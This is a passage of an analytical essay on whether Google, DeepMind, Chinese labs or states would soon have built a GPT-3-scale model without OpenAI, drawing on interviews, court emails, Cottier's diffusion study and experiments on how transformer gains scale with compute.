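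Google's researchers knew years before the transformer that size could help. Dean described an early Google Brain network, trained on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, that was probably about fifty times larger than any before it. One of its artificial neurons came to respond to cats, although no one had labelled cats in the training data, and Dean concluded that Google should keep scaling up. But a general belief in larger networks, even when held by one of the company's most influential engineers, was not enough to produce a GPT-3.

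Patel also asked Shazeer whether Google regretted publishing the transformer, given how much it had helped competitors. Shazeer replied that "probably we did need to see the size of the opportunity", often by looking at what other companies were doing. If he is right, some of Google's later scaling was a reaction to OpenAI and would be missing from baseline 1. When asked earlier whether the field's big ideas had been inevitable, he said that in a sense they were in the air, and in a sense "you need some group to go do it".

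Shazeer and Dean were leading Gemini when they gave this interview, and had a strong incentive to present Google's slow start as patience. Both have since left Google. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean was leaving to found a company, and a former colleague quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) said Shazeer had left before Dean.

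### Training a model and releasing it

Google's treatment of its chatbots shows that a company can be willing to train a large model but unwilling to release it. Dean told Patel that Google employees could use Meena well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and that many chatted with it over lunch during the pandemic. Google held it back because it made things up and sometimes said offensive things. Dean explained that people at Google judged it as they would a search engine, which should ideally be right every time. They did not appreciate how useful it could be for tasks that people don't use a search engine for, such as drafting a note to a vet. He said that "maybe" Google would have liked to release it earlier.

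Shazeer argued within Google for going faster. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that he had circulated a memo called "Meena Eats the World", predicting that the technology could replace Google's search engine. He left in 2021, after Google declined to release the chatbot, and founded Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on Meena. Google brought Shazeer back in 2024. The dispute was over release, so his departure does not prove that Google would not have scaled, as is sometimes claimed. Shazeer had worked on LaMDA while at Google, and in the year after he left, the company published PaLM, which was about four times as large as LaMDA.

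Google's response to ChatGPT supports the same conclusion. According to The New York Times, its management declared a "code red" in December 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, which Google had first announced almost two years earlier. Google could move this fast because it already had the model. After ChatGPT, it had more to lose by not releasing it.

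In baseline 1, if Google had trained a model like GPT-3 by about 2021, OpenAI's restraint would have delayed the first such model only a little. But if Google had then kept the model to itself, the result would have resembled baseline 5, in which OpenAI scales in secret, with Google in OpenAI's place.

The resemblance to baseline 5 is incomplete, because Google usually published papers even when it offered no product. It published its description of Meena in the same month that OpenAI published the scaling laws, and it released the trained parameters of T5 for anyone to use. Rival researchers would have learned a fair amount from a GPT-3 built by Google, but they might not have learned it quickly, since DeepMind kept Gopher unpublished for about a year.

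What Google wanted to do hardly matters for baseline 3, in which all leading laboratories hold back together. Because Google had a pod of TPUs, no agreement to hold back could have worked without Google.

### What OpenAI's founders expected of Google

Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015, with Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others, largely because they expected Google to develop AI first. Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI over the company's move towards a for-profit structure, and the case, *Musk v. Altman*, made many of the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, who later ran OpenAI, was making the replaceability argument five years before the company trained GPT-3.

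Musk agreed about Google's strength. When Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, he told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless compared with what Google or Facebook was spending, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). He was especially afraid of DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* collects the relevant court documents, including a February 2016 email in which Musk warned that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people in the world. In another message, quoted by Digitpatrox, he worried that OpenAI was not on course to catch up and that making it a non-profit might have been a mistake.

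In late December 2018, Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant beside DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, at "0%. Not 1%." That month he also told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". According to the timeline of the dispute that OpenAI published in December 2024, it had realised in early 2017 that it would need billions for computing.

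Microsoft made a large investment in OpenAI in 2019, so Musk's condition was partly met. Even so, GPT-3 appeared seventeen months after his email, and Jones put its cost at roughly $15 million. Google did have far more money, chips and researchers, as Musk said, but he was wrong to infer that it would therefore pull further ahead. Anyone who argues from Google's resources that it would soon have trained a GPT-3 is making the same kind of inference.

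The emails are also not specific about how AGI would be built. The founders expected Google or DeepMind to build it, but did not predict that either would train a very large text predictor. In December 2018 Musk supported his pessimism with a link to an article about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015, but a company can dominate a field and still neglect one part of it. Altman also did not always rate DeepMind so highly. In an undated note, which PC Gamer places between 2016 and 2018, he worried about the race with Hassabis and wrote "gotta get there first", but he also predicted that DeepMind would never do much that was interesting.

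The emails are better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed than anything said in court, because their senders wrote them before GPT-3 and mostly without expecting a judge to read them. But the parties to the lawsuit chose which messages to publish, and OpenAI released several of these to show that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company. Musk's pessimism about Google also supported his side of an argument about money and control. By early 2020 OpenAI's leaders could also have checked their expectations against what Google was doing. Google's public papers on Mesh-TensorFlow, T5 and Meena showed that it could train a model like GPT-3 but had so far chosen to train other things.

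At the trial in April 2026, Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015. "There was no counterbalance," he said (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His testimony matches his emails, but it also supported his claim that he had founded OpenAI for the public good. The court never resolved the larger dispute, because in May the jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), which adds that he intends to appeal.

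On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before the start-up Stability AI "or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to find funding. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted the email after it came out in the case. It complicates baseline 5 because releases are usually assumed to spur rivals on, whereas Altman expected this one to hold some of them back. He was talking about small newcomers, however, and Google's reaction to ChatGPT soon afterwards shows that a rich competitor could respond differently.

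### Musk's view in 2026

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which at the time had "more or less a monopoly on AI". Anthropic then split off from OpenAI and became the leader in the field. Musk said these events had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which he had not really intended. The interview is transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

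His remark applies to baseline 2, in which nobody founds OpenAI, rather than to the 2020 decision. It also leaves out what Google would have gained. Musk said in his pre-trial testimony that Sutskever had gone back and forth several times between OpenAI and Google, and that Brin, Hassabis and Google's other founder, Larry Page, did everything they could to keep him. Without OpenAI, Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google. Google might then have had two prominent researchers who wanted to scale language models, Sutskever and Shazeer, but no rival to show it how large the opportunity was.

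Musk has personal reasons for seeing it this way, since he had just lost his case against OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company. In the same answer he said that "all roads lead to acceleration", so one can either be sad about it or join in. That conclusion helps justify his own decision to join in. It also undercuts his admission, because if every road led to faster AI, founding OpenAI can't have made much difference to the outcome.

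## Observation: who followed GPT-3, and how fast

Companies other than Google could also have taken OpenAI's place. By September 2022 about ten other developers had trained language models comparable to GPT-3, including an Israeli start-up, a South Korean web company and a loose collaboration of researchers using a French public supercomputer. But they all finished their models after seeing GPT-3, so the fact that so many did it within about two years doesn't show that any of them would soon have done it without OpenAI.

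### Which models counted and how long they took

Ben Cottier traced these models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). The study took him about 500 hours and drew on interviews or emails with about 30 experts. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it generates text by predicting the next token, uses all its parameters on every token, and took at least $10^{23}$ operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took. Thirteen models, including GPT-3 itself, qualified by September 2022. The table lists the main followers outside Google's own research division, plus PanGu-α, which had enough parameters but too little training compute to qualify. Cottier estimated most of the dates when training ended.

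| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training finished | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab and others | 207 | About October 2020 | 5 | April 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | December 2020 | 7 | December 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 | About May 2021 | 12 | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 | About June 2021 | 13 | August 2021 |
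| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | About July 2021 | 14 | October 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 | About July 2021 | 14 | October 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with Peng Cheng Lab | 260 | About September 2021 | 16 | December 2021 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 | January 2022 | 20 | May 2022 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 | July 2022 | 26 | July 2022 |

Cottier was 90 percent confident that Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 as closely as possible was OPT-175B, which Meta published 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Either interval could be called "the lag", but the one to OPT-175B is about three times as long as the one to Gopher.

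The longer gap, 23 months, is a poor measure of ability. Meta's project lasted only about 78 days, 33 of them on training, and the company took another four months to publish. Most of the 23 months had passed before the project started. Other developers could have made a copy sooner but had little reason to, since a model in a new language or of record size attracts more attention than a replica. Size was also a poor measure of success. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, a newsletter article that listed the successors as they appeared, cautioned that the larger ones were not necessarily better than GPT-3.

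### Money, skill and publicity

Access to compute held the followers back most, according to Rethink Priorities, followed by engineering skill. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $33 million, and that the total was $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. That total is about three times Jones's 2020 figure, which also included labour. Meta's OPT-175B cost much less, about $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total, and its core team had 11 people, compared with about 25 at OpenAI. Meta had a newer generation of Nvidia chips, better public software and two years of other people's published experience.

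Skill could partly replace money. Cottier thought that only the three to seven best laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 on a compute budget of about $2 million, but that four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it with $10 million, because they could waste more chip time and start over when a run failed.

EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, had the opposite problem. Its members set out to replicate GPT-3, and a cloud company, CoreWeave, gave them free use of its chips. They still couldn't get enough chips, and in February 2022 they released a model with 20 billion parameters instead. Sid Black, who contributed most to it, estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that the team had the skill to replicate GPT-3. Cottier suspected this was too optimistic, since the team never faced the problems that arise at full size.

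Google and DeepMind had the money and skill to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier concluded that they lacked insight into how useful it would be and how predictably scaling would improve it. This agrees with Google's record before 2020. It also makes the example of GPT-3 especially important, because it could provide that insight.

Publicity about GPT-3 accelerated followers most, ahead of donated compute and free software for training large models. Much of that publicity came from access to the model. OpenAI's staff had deliberately written a dull paper and released it without the blog post that usually accompanied their major results. For six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their later peak. Searches peaked in the second half of July 2020, after early users had posted demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working software. Baseline 5, in which OpenAI trains its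 models in secret, therefore removes both the paper, which informed specialists at rival laboratories, and the demonstrations, which reached executives and investors who would never have read the paper.

Published details helped too, though less. Cottier estimated that knowing all of a model's training settings saves a follower about 8 percent of the compute. EleutherAI's members probably saved a month by copying GPT-3's settings, but they lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training code.

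### How Cottier reached six months

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on scaling language models by six months at both Google and DeepMind, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. He started by estimating, in three ways, how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than an expert would have predicted just beforehand.

| Method | GPT-3 early by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
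| Upper edge of the same trend | 2 months | 50% |
| Opinion of one researcher | 12 months | 20% |

For the average trend, Cottier extended five trend lines through the training compute of earlier models. They reached GPT-3's level between 9 and 75 months after it actually appeared, and he took a weighted average. But the largest model of its day is never an average one. He noticed that language models about ten times above the trend line were common, so he also looked up when the line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was July 2020. The researcher in the last row had trained large models at an AI safety laboratory and thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in its direction about a year early. Together the three give

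$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

with an interval of 5 to 17 months.

Cottier then lowered the figure to six. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with large language models, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but no surprise, and the trend lines did not fully reflect the growing interest in such models since 2018. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind, however, told him that GPT-3 had given the company "an organizational push". Cottier widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

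The result depends heavily on Cottier's weights. With equal weights the starting figure would be 13 months, and with the upper edge of the trend alone it would be two months. The three methods also disagree by more than the interval of 5 to 17 months suggests. Concluding that GPT-3 made others hurry because it came early also takes judgement, since a model can arrive ahead of trend without changing anyone's plans. Cottier warned that many of his conclusions rested on logical argument and intuition, with little hard evidence, and he could not tell whether rivals had reacted to the paper, the later publicity or inside knowledge from before publication.

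Despite these weaknesses, the estimate is unusually useful because it compares what Google and DeepMind did with what they would have done without the example. A list of release dates cannot show this difference.

### Why a short lag is weak evidence

A company that wants to build a new kind of model has to decide that it is worth the money and then build it. GPT-3 shortened both stages for later companies. It removed most of the doubt about whether such a model would be any good, and the paper described a design and training settings that worked. A short lag after GPT-3 therefore shows that imitation was easy. Independent discovery could have been just as quick or taken years.

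The observed lag is still informative, because it sets a minimum. Let $L$ be the number of months between the GPT-3 paper and the completion of a rival's model, and $s$ the number of months by which GPT-3 sped that rival up. Without GPT-3, the rival would have finished

$$T = L + s$$

months after May 2020. For Gopher, $L$ is 7. If $s$ is 6, as Cottier guessed, DeepMind would have finished about 13 months after the date of the GPT-3 paper, in mid-2021. His interval for $s$ gives anything from 8 to 25 months.

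This is hard to reconcile with another of Cottier's estimates. He thought that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws, someone else would have taken about six months, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months, to discover either the laws or a model with GPT-3's capabilities. Six months may be right for the scaling laws, but it looks too short for the model. DeepMind needed seven months even with GPT-3 to spur it on, and no other known developer matched GPT-3 faster, so a developer without that example would have had to be faster than all of those that had it. About a year fits the record better and is still within Cottier's interval.

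The minimum would be wrong if GPT-3 had slowed a rival down. A laboratory with a similar model almost ready might have lost the race to publish, then held its model back to add something new. Cottier thought this less than 50 percent likely, because the extra work should have taken under six months and nothing relevant appeared in that time. The lack of publications is only moderately reassuring, since DeepMind waited a year after training Gopher to publish it.

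OpenAI also held GPT-3 back for a while. A senior employee said in a later interview that the company had delayed the paper by months, partly out of concern about speeding up the field, and had worried throughout that someone else would publish first. People at OpenAI may have overestimated that threat, as Musk had with DeepMind. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that GPT-3's training ended in October 2019. If so, Gopher came 14 months after GPT-3 was trained, and OpenAI decided to build GPT-3 in 2019, somewhat before the starting point of baseline 1.

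### Models that were growing before GPT-3

Models that other companies built before May 2020 cannot be imitations of GPT-3, so they offer a cleaner test. In September 2019 the chip-maker Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a language model with 8.3 billion parameters. In February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, with 17 billion. The largest dense language model had thus roughly doubled in size in five months without any help from OpenAI's scaling beyond GPT-2. At that rate, others would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters around June 2021, about 13 months after GPT-3. Starting the trend at GPT-2 in February 2019 gives faster growth and an earlier date, in early 2021.

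The estimated delay of 8 to 13 months is rough, because it relies on a trend drawn through only two points and on parameter count, which is a poor measure of compute. But it is close to the figure for DeepMind above, which comes from different evidence.

Neither model was wholly independent of OpenAI. Nvidia's engineers had based theirs closely on GPT-2, and Microsoft was already an investor in OpenAI. It is also doubtful that either company meant to keep scaling. In an online discussion in August 2020, one participant described Nvidia's model as practically an afterthought and Microsoft's as mainly a test of its training software. The participant still expected scaling to continue, because companies could see that bigger models worked better and would pay for them one step at a time. In this participant's view, OpenAI's belief in scale had let it get ahead by "at best a handful of years".

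Another participant replied that companies often neglect obvious improvements for a long time. Many could have afforded large neural networks for recognising images years before 2012, but the breakthrough network, AlexNet, came only once the hardware cost about $1,000 and a few enthusiasts could pay for it themselves. The participant also pointed out that 86 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody seemed to have announced a new dense model even as large as Turing-NLG, let alone GPT-3.

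This observation was accurate for public announcements, but 86 days was too early to conclude much. Meta later needed almost that long to plan and train OPT-175B, and DeepMind trained Gopher before the end of the year. The lack of announcements makes it unlikely that several companies had nearly finished models of GPT-3's size when it appeared. But it doesn't show whether other companies were a year away or had no such plans, which is what the two participants were arguing about.

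Irving said DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, because he and his colleagues wanted to use them in alignment research. His account is some evidence that at least one rival had its own reason to build larger models before GPT-3, though DeepMind had recruited him from OpenAI.

### China and South Korea

In 2020, searches for GPT-3 made up a larger share of all Google searches in China than in any other country. South Korea ranked second, at about a third of the Chinese level, and the United States ranked seventeenth. Developers in China and South Korea were among the first to announce models similar in size to GPT-3.

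PanGu-α came from a team at Huawei, the start-up Recurrent AI, Peking University and Peng Cheng Lab, a state-sponsored laboratory in Shenzhen. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) explain in *PanGu-α* that they wanted a very large Chinese model because outsiders had only limited access to GPT-3 and its training text was mostly English. They based the model's basic design partly on GPT-3's success and partly on their own experiments. OpenAI had shown that such a model worked but controlled who could use it, which gave a Chinese developer a reason to build another one.

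Zeng and colleagues trained the model on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend chips, so a Chinese team had the hardware for a serious attempt without buying from Nvidia. They did not complete it on GPT-3's scale. As Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, report, the team stopped after 40 billion tokens, where GPT-3 had used 300 billion. The usual formula gives

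$$6 \times (2.07 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \approx 5 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

or about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, despite the larger number of parameters. Cottier thought the team had run out of time or money or had hit a technical problem, and saw no way to tell which. If he is also right that training ended around October 2020, the team must have moved very fast after the GPT-3 paper or have had much of the machinery ready beforehand. Huawei was certainly developing its chips and training software already. The decision to use them for a GPT-3-sized text predictor is harder to date.

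The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute sponsored by China's science ministry and the city of Beijing, opened in November 2018. Ding and Xiao describe it as apparently the country's most ambitious project aimed explicitly at AGI. According to VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap*, the Beijing government gave it 340 million yuan ($53.3 million) in 2018 and 2019 alone. By Cottier's estimate, that would have paid for all the compute for GPT-3, including the failed experiments.

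BAAI began WuDao, its programme of large models, in October 2020. That December it released its first Chinese language model, built with Tsinghua University, which had 2.6 billion parameters and took about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's compute to train. In 2021 BAAI announced WuDao 2.0. Feng's *US-China tech war* describes it as a language model with 1.75 trillion parameters, built by more than 100 scientists. Ding and Xiao found that the name covered separate models for text, images and both together, and that no paper clearly described one with 1.75 trillion parameters. The dense version of WuDao's main language model had 11 billion, the same as Google's T5 from 2019. The announcement shows that BAAI wanted to be seen as ahead of OpenAI, but it is poor evidence that BAAI could have taken OpenAI's place in 2020.

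Two Chinese companies came closer to GPT-3 in late 2021. Inspur, a server maker, used slightly more compute for Yuan 1.0 than OpenAI had for GPT-3, and its researchers made the comparison themselves. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan partly on chips at Peng Cheng Lab. Ding and Xiao give two figures for the model's compute, one about equal to GPT-3's and the other about an eighth as large, so the true amount is uncertain.

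HyperCLOVA was a private project of Naver, a South Korean web company. Naver introduced a new supercomputer in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, and announced the model in May 2021. Its researchers called an 82-billion-parameter version a Korean variant of GPT-3, so they were clearly following it. Estimates of the full model's compute range from about a sixth of GPT-3's to twice as much. Naver had total assets of roughly $13 billion, so a training run costing a few million dollars was a small risk once OpenAI had shown what such a run would produce.

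### France and the United Arab Emirates

BLOOM is the clearest case of a Western state paying for a GPT-3-sized model. French public research agencies granted about €3 million worth of computing time on Jean Zay, a national supercomputer near Paris. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started the project, called BigScience, and did much of the engineering with volunteers from universities and industry. Work began in 2021, and the model was released in July 2022. One of the lead engineers described its architecture as very similar to GPT-3's. The project's members wanted a model that anyone could download and study, a goal that made sense only because OpenAI had built GPT-3 and kept it closed.

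France had a large supercomputer with AI chips, Jean Zay, running in 2019, before GPT-3 appeared. But the proposal to use it for a language model of GPT-3's size came later, from a company and a group of volunteers.

The Technology Innovation Institute, funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, developed the Falcon models. It started training Falcon-40B in December 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, and released it in 2023. The developers wrote that they had broadly adapted the architecture from the GPT-3 paper, and they rented the chips from Amazon. Later that year they released a version with 180 billion parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with about twelve times GPT-3's compute. A rich state without a leading AI company could thus overtake GPT-3 by a wide margin once it had a published recipe and could rent chips from a cloud provider.

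### Would a state have gone first?

The case for a state begins with hardware. In 2020 the United States government's Summit supercomputer held more than 27,000 Nvidia V100 chips, the type OpenAI used for GPT-3. Each has a rated speed of about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. Suppose a team could have used a fifth of that speed across the whole machine. Training GPT-3 would then have taken

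$$\frac{3.14 \times 10^{23}}{27{,}000 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 0.2} \approx 465{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or between five and six days. No government would have needed to build anything new, only to interrupt other research for a week, plus however long the preparatory experiments took.

China had suitable institutions as well. It had founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017 and Peng Cheng Lab and BAAI in 2018, each of which brought together public money, university researchers and companies. Ding and Xiao contrast this arrangement with China's usual practice of awarding research grants, and suggest that the arrangement may suit large models better because they cost so much to build. In baseline 1, these laboratories could also have read the scaling-law paper in January 2020. A state that cared about national prestige, had chips to spare and did not need to make a profit might have taken the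 risk before a company did.

However, no state is known to have planned a language model of anything like GPT-3's size before GPT-3, and neither Cottier nor Ding and Xiao describe such a project. Their surveys could have missed a plan that was abandoned or classified, and Cottier thought it plausible that an intelligence agency had a secret project, though he knew of none. But governments' public actions suggest that they had no such plan. BAAI had the money for a year and a half before GPT-3 and started WuDao only afterwards. Chinese researchers used the newest Sunway supercomputer for a very large model, BaGuaLu, only in April 2022.

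Owning the hardware was also not enough. Every GPT-3-like model that Cottier found came from a well-funded AI company or from a collaboration that included one, and he was 85 percent confident that no state laboratory had publicly produced one alone. He suggested that governments struggle to hire the necessary engineers because companies offer better pay, more prestige and less bureaucracy. So states tended to provide chips or money to people who already had the skill. Such sponsorship depends on a convincing proposal, which was far easier to write after GPT-3. Even in 2022, Cottier saw only a 10 percent chance that, within five years, a Western government agency would give an academic group $10 million or more to train a language model.

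Chinese developers had less compute to spare than the headlines suggested. PanGu-α's training run was shortened, and Alibaba cut training for its PLUG model from a planned 120 days to 35. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared companies' research from 2010 to mid-2023 and found a wider gap. Huawei and Tencent published more AI papers than most American companies, but Chinese companies other than the image-recognition company SenseTime received far fewer citations per author than Google or Microsoft. The comparison somewhat understates Chinese work, because much of it appeared outside the academic venues in the dataset.

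In the same study, Cottier and colleagues counted which earlier inventions were used in the ten largest language models with public documentation. Inventions from Google, excluding DeepMind, appeared most often, and OpenAI's appeared about a third as often. Most of the technical ingredients would therefore have existed without OpenAI. Prompting a model with examples may be an exception. Cottier and colleagues credit it to the GPT-3 paper, and it gave other companies a reason to build such models at all. The count is also subject to the imitation problem, since developers who set out to follow GPT-3 chose the parts that suited a model of that kind.

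Google led in training compute for much of the 2010s, and OpenAI caught up within a few years of its founding. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2023 it had the third-largest known training run. A newcomer could evidently catch up fast, but Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3, so its speed is weak evidence of how a company without them would have fared. Meta had ample money and its own researchers but trailed throughout. The gap was narrowest in May 2022, when Meta's largest training run was about a sixth the size of the largest overall.

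These rankings cover the years up to 2023 and don't necessarily hold for later years. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese models with downloadable weights as now unavoidable in global competition, and notes that Alibaba was developing its Qwen models long before the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous worldwide. China's later strength makes it more plausible that a Chinese laboratory would eventually have reached GPT-3's level without an American example. In 2020 and 2021, the more likely replacement was a company such as DeepMind, Google or Microsoft. The states matter more to baseline 3, in which the leading laboratories agree to wait, because an agreement among American and British companies would have left out Huawei, Naver and BAAI when the scaling laws were already published and chips were getting cheaper every year.

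## Controlled experiments: how far transformer progress depended on scale

If every leading laboratory had kept its models small for some years, as in baselines 3 and 4, researchers would still have worked on better algorithms. Whoever started scaling later would have had those algorithms as well as cheaper chips. The size of the resulting jump depends on how much the past decade's improvements help small models and whether anyone would have found them without training large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old and new designs side by side and concluded that most of the measured progress came from two changes whose value grows with compute, including the transformer, which had been public since 2017.

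### The gain as a function of compute

Researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs $10^{18}$ operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs a quarter as many, the gain is 4. A single figure is enough to describe the gain only if it is the same for small and large models.

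Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function $f(C)$. A model trained with the old method on compute $C$ performs as well as one trained with the new method on compute $C/f(C)$. In their experiments, loss fell as a power of compute towards a floor of 1.9, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. If the loss above the floor is $A\,C^{-a}$ for the old method and $B\,C^{-b}$ for the new one, setting the two equal gives

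$$f(C) = (A/B)^{1/b}\; C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ cancels and the gain is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, so the method is a scale-dependent improvement.

### Swapping out one component at a time

In their first set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a fifty-thousandth of GPT-3's size. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

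| Component | Newer version | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (keeps internal values in range) | Before each block | After each block | 1.87 |
| Optimiser (decides how to adjust the parameters) | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Position encoding (marks where each token stands) | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function (applied within each layer) | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule (shrinks the adjustments over time) | Cosine | Two others | Under 1.05 |

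The gains are small, and they don't multiply. If they did, reverting four of the components together (all but the optimiser) would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of 1.33. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates the value of each. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. The 1.33 figure is rough, because it comes from curves fitted across many runs, and individual training curves give 2.7.

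Going all the way from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, well below the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate estimates. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design for language before the transformer, read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. For changes they could not test, Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts (the sparse design that Google used in Switch), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9-fold gain gives a total of about 76 for small models.

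### Two changes that grow with scale

To see whether the gains depended on size, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for one built as in 2017 and 0.067 for the LSTM. Switching from the LSTM to the 2017 transformer therefore raised the exponent by about a third, while six years of refinements to the transformer hardly changed it.

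With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, $1 - a/b$ is 0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9.

| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| A loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| A stricter loss threshold | 29 |
| Compute levels of 2017 | About 77 |
| Compute frontier of 2023 ($1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations) | 352 |

The formula approximately reproduces the last row from the first. At a loss of 5.3 the transformer used about $10^{15}$ operations, so the LSTM needed about $7.9 \times 10^{15}$. The 2023 figure is 1.6 million times larger, and 1.6 million to the power 0.28 is about 55, which raises the ratio from 7.9 to roughly 430. The published ratio of 352 is for the 2017-style transformer. Multiplying it by 1.33 for the later components gives about 470, which is close enough to 430 given the rounded exponents.

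The second change corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow roughly in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. The correction is known as Chinchilla, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

Gundlach and colleagues took DeepMind's formula for the loss as given and calculated how much compute the older rule wastes, but did not test the Chinchilla correction by experiment. By their equation, the waste is a factor of about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ operations, 1.8 at $10^{21}$, 3.7 at the 2023 frontier and 11 at GPT-3's compute. Under the older rule, GPT-3 would have had about 510 billion parameters and been trained on 100 billion tokens. OpenAI did not follow the rule that far, and GPT-3's actual split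 wasted only a factor of about three.

Multiplying 352 by 3.7, and by 2.6 for everything that does not depend on scale, gives the total of about 3,360. Factors multiply but their logarithms add, so the two scale-dependent changes account for

$$\frac{\ln 352 + \ln 3.7}{\ln 3360} = \frac{5.86 + 1.31}{8.12} \approx 88\%$$

of the total, 72 percent from the transformer and 16 percent from Chinchilla.

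### How firm the 3,360 is

Most of that total depends on a small difference between two exponents, measured on tiny models. The LSTM runs stopped below $10^{17}$ operations, five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 frontier. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent either way, holding the loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with the 6,930 their abstract gives for the same period. They also admit that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap.

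Earlier evidence on scaling slopes is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech, while Bansal and colleagues found little difference in slope between designs in machine translation, at least as the training data grew. The direction of the result is fairly certain, but its size is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

The "2023 frontier" is also a lower level of compute than the name suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that it comes from a trend line through many notable models. GPT-3 had used 24 times as much compute three years earlier. By the same extrapolation, the transformer's advantage at GPT-3's compute was a factor of about 800.

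### The 22,000-fold estimate and its corrections

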